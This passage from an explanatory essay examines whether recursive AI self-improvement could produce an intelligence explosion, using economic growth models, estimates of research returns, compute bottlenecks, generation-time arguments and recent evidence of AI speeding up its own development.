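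Scores can also level off below 100 per cent because the test is faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that could reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer might therefore have stayed near 84 per cent and seemed to have reached a limit. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a higher score could have come from memory.

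## Can diminishing returns still produce fast growth?

A faulty test can make progress seem to stop when it hasn't, but the gains from self-improvement may also really shrink. In Walsh's halving example, the gains never add up to more than a doubling. Other shrinking gains, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, add up without limit.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many rounds fit into two years. A machine whose gains halve each round would approach twice its original intelligence by the end of those two years and grow no further. A machine whose gains shrink as 1/n would exceed any level of intelligence within two years, even though each gain is smaller than the last.

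Walsh thinks most AI systems so far have shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote of a "complexity brake". Allen argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make further progress. Neither measured this brake, but economists have tried to.

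### How economists model research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, which several researchers have since applied to AI:

dA/dt = d × L^m × A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and the d on the right is a constant. The exponent m, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If m is 1/2, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent b, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If b is 1/2, then once technology is four times as good, the same number of researchers improve it by only half as large a percentage each year.

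Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, dL^m/A^b. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. To keep the rate steady, L^m has to grow as fast as A^b. Jones suggested that technology has grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

AI could turn better technology directly into more research labour. Suppose that AI can do all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning the amount of AI labour that one unit of computing power provides. With a fixed stock of computing C, the labour is L = CA. Jones's equation then becomes

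dA/dt = d × (CA)^m × A^(1−b) = dC^m × A^(1+m−b)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with k = dC^m and r = 1 + m − b. Each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^m, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^b, because ideas are harder to find. The percentage growth rate therefore rises as A grows if m is greater than b. The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

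| | m = 0.6, b = 0.4 | m = 0.5, b = 0.5 | m = 0.4, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | the same | 15% longer |
| Time to grow 1,000-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time to grow 1,000,000-fold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinite after | 7.7 years | never | never |

Returns diminish in all three cases because each additional researcher contributes less than the last and ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates in the first case because each improvement adds enough labour to outweigh both effects.

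Growth can also be fast when m is less than b. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, the case with r = 0.8 would reach a thousandfold increase in 20 months. Growth would slow throughout, but people living through those 20 months might not notice the slowdown.

Ord treats this model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model assumes that AI can already do every part of the research, so it may overstate how easy growth is.

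### Do harder ideas rule out acceleration?

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in fields from agriculture to computer chips and found that it had fallen in almost all of them. By 2014, for example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

Thorstad uses this finding in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. An intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He doubts that it would, because discoveries get harder, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and computing has physical and economic limits. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in intelligence. He concludes that defenders of the idea need much stronger evidence than they have offered, not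 that an explosion is impossible.

But the figures for chips don't support him as clearly as they seem to. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. When growth is steady, the model implies that

m/b = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

so m/b is about 5 for chips, far above the threshold of 1. Research productivity fell 18-fold, but if chips had supplied research labour in proportion to their power, progress would have accelerated anyway.

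In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined a similar case, described by Ord, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The example leaves out the growing difficulty of the work, but including it by setting m = 1 and b = 0.2, to match the record for chips, delays infinite speed only to about 4.7 years.

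Nobody expects that to happen, mainly because each generation of chips has needed more expensive factories, and new factories take years to build however quickly anyone can design them. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is a smaller obstacle. Thorstad's objections about bottlenecks and about how little intelligence extra computing adds are stronger here than his objection about research productivity.

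Yudkowsky made the opposing case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He examines the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using gains in thinking ability to look for further gains. His main evidence is human evolution. Over the last few million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size and became far more capable. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each step required vastly more natural selection than the one before, so he infers that returns didn't diminish steeply between ape and human intelligence.

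He also points out that people have made all their scientific progress with brains that hardly changed. If unchanged brains could produce exponential progress on ever harder problems, brains that improved along with everything else should do better. The same reasoning puts m/b above 1 for chips.

The evolutionary evidence is weaker than the argument from science. It comes from a single lineage, nobody can measure how much selection each improvement required, and part of what people can do beyond apes comes from language and shared knowledge. It also provides little information about returns above the human level, where an intelligence explosion would have to take place.

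### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have tried to estimate m/b for the software side of AI, where improvements don't need new factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. The most commonly used figure is a threefold improvement per year. Other estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a leading model.

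Research effort has grown quickly too. Staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. If total effort and efficiency both triple each year, m/b is 1, the border between accelerating and slowing growth. m/b is about 0.4 with the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress and about 2.1 with the highest.

Other studies leave similar uncertainty. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), found that better software doesn't accelerate its own growth if the amount of research labour stays fixed. It is harder to determine whether it would once AI supplied the labour. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used a middle value of 1.2 for the ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

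This spread exists partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually work out how much of an improvement extra computing explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. The companies' staff numbers also include many people who do no research.

These estimates come from human research, and m could be lower for AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive.

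Adding more agents may not help much either. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that many agents working in parallel solve problems sooner, but that the gains shrink very quickly on harder problems. A million copies with the same biases may also repeat each other's work more than a million people would.

### Can researchers do without more computing?

AI researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and only about 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI suddenly supplied a thousand times as much research labour, the computing power available for experiments might limit progress.

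Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be labour and E the computing available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. A standard formula for research effort is

R = [(1/3)L^ρ + (2/3)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Labour has a weight of one third, which is roughly the share of a leading model's development cost that goes to researchers' salaries. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3). The table shows the result of increasing labour a thousandfold while computing stays the same.

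| σ | How labour and computing combine | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Labour can largely replace computing | 126 times as much |
| 1 | Labour can partly replace computing | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | Each is of little use without the other | 1.5 times as much |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort by more than half. When σ is below 1, the returns exponent also falls during growth, because extra labour matters less as it becomes more abundant. A loop that starts above the threshold will therefore eventually fall below it.

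Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' spending responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends partly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments or need larger ones each time the leading models grow, in which case a fixed amount of computing supports fewer useful experiments every year.

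There is some evidence for the pessimistic view. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much recent algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until someone provides more computing.

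However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were looking for them. Companies with rapidly growing stocks of chips have little reason to study how to make the best use of a fixed stock. Researchers who couldn't get more chips would have a strong reason to study this, and many academics are already in that position. A shortage of computing might therefore slow researchers down less than the past record suggests.

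Thinking faster also isn't the same as adding workers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. Such a researcher wouldn't duplicate effort the way 50 separate researchers might, but it would still have to wait for its experiments.

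Even plentiful computing wouldn't prevent every bottleneck. If AI can improve only some parts of training, progress may accelerate for a while and then stall because the other parts hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". A spurt can also end because one component reaches its limit. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

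### How long does one round take?

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, as scientists do for populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions.

A tiny gain per round can produce fast growth if the rounds are short. Yudkowsky's paper gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was only 1.0006 times as large as the one before, but a generation took only about a tenth of a second on average, so the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes.

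Suppose each round adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. A then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, about 3.3 million. It stays finite after any number of rounds, whereas in the continuous version, dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite at t = 1. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so A will still be finite on that date.

Ord proves a general result. Let T_n be the time that round n takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds. Then A becomes infinite in a finite time if, and only if,

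ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

where each sum covers all the rounds. If the total time is infinite, the machine completes only finitely many rounds by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the total gain is finite, A has a ceiling, as in the halving example. If both conditions hold, the machine finishes every round by a fixed date and passes every level on the way.

The generation time must therefore fall to zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. If round n takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, for the same reason that gains of 1/n add up without limit. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100.6 years. Ord uses two loops to show how sharp this boundary is, and the table shows both starting from A = 1.

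| Round n takes | Round n does this to A | A after three rounds | A after 100 years | Ever infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n years | multiplies it by 2^A | 2,048 | finite but unimaginably large | no |
| 1/n^1.01 years | adds 1/n | about 2.8 | about 517 | yes, after 100.6 years |

Whether a model predicts infinite growth is a poor guide to how fast growth would be in any period people care about. The loop that never becomes infinite passes 2,000 in less than two years, while the other takes more than a century to become infinite and has only reached about 517 in the year before it does.

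Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after that, and so on. Capability then rises roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although its early stages look like hyperbolic growth. Ord thinks this pattern is more likely than hyperbolic growth if AI research does accelerate, because a real generation time will almost certainly stop falling at some point. Designing a new scaffold, the software around a model, can take seconds, but better scaffolds can improve an unchanged model only up to a limit.

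### Four phases and a plateau

Ord suggests how an explosion might unfold if each round raises capability by a constant percentage. At first people do all the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the work, the generation time shrinks and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

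Suppose each round raises A by 50 per cent. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without that minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. The rounds reach the one-month minimum after about 9.2 years, by which time A has grown about 17,000-fold. A then grows about 130-fold every year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, A will get close to it in a little over two more years.

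Growth in this example is explosive by any ordinary standard, even with limits on its speed and on how far it can go. The outcome depends on numbers that nobody knows, especially the shortest possible generation time. If that time were six months instead of one month, the rounds would stop shortening after about five years, and A would then grow only 2.25-fold a year.

Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will become infinite, since that depends on what happens at every later level. The feedback loop could become stronger or weaker than it looks now.

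### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more modest question, which is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour and computing stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The paper puts the return to research, the ratio m/b, at 1. It measures capability on Epoch's index and estimates that a 10 per cent improvement in efficiency raises capability by about 0.6 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.6 points have to increase research effort by about 10 per cent, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

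The actual response seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI may not have made engineers any more productive. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain occurred over those 16 points, each point increased productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they judge that the loop did not sustain itself over this period.

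This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. With the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent per point to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be strong enough. With the 1.5-fold estimate, the threshold rises to about 42 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough. They expect the response to capability to increase, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

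In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply a factor of less than two. He also points to OpenAI's finding that its models succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, far shorter than the tasks their benchmark results suggest they can do.

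A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress. Let s be its strength, so that s = 1 is the threshold. Each 1 per cent of progress from people and hardware leads to a further s per cent, which leads to s² per cent, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

At s = 1/2, the sum is the halving series again, and the pace of progress doubles. The estimate of 9 per cent per point gives s = 0.56, at which progress eventually becomes about 2.3 times as fast. If Naam's estimate measures the same thing, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop speeds up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent.

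Newer evidence suggests a larger effect. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain.

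If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A loop with a strength of about 0.42 would eventually produce this speed-up. But a stronger loop could produce the same speed-up in its first year, before most of its effects had arrived, so the speed-up doesn't show that the loop is below the threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR found no significant bottlenecks, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The scores are also on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

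Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a less dramatic conclusion with an economic model. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's result. If ideas are getting harder to find, b is above 0, but whether growth accelerates depends on how b compares with m.

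Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these loops add up, so with a research loop of 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute only 0.44 to reach a total of 1. The economic loops are slower, though, because companies have to sell their products and build data centres before they can use the extra computing.

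Near the threshold, small changes in strength make a large difference. At s = 0.8, progress is eventually five times as fast as it would be without the loop, and at s = 0.9, ten times as fast. In both cases the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. But Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year, which he thinks could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated further.
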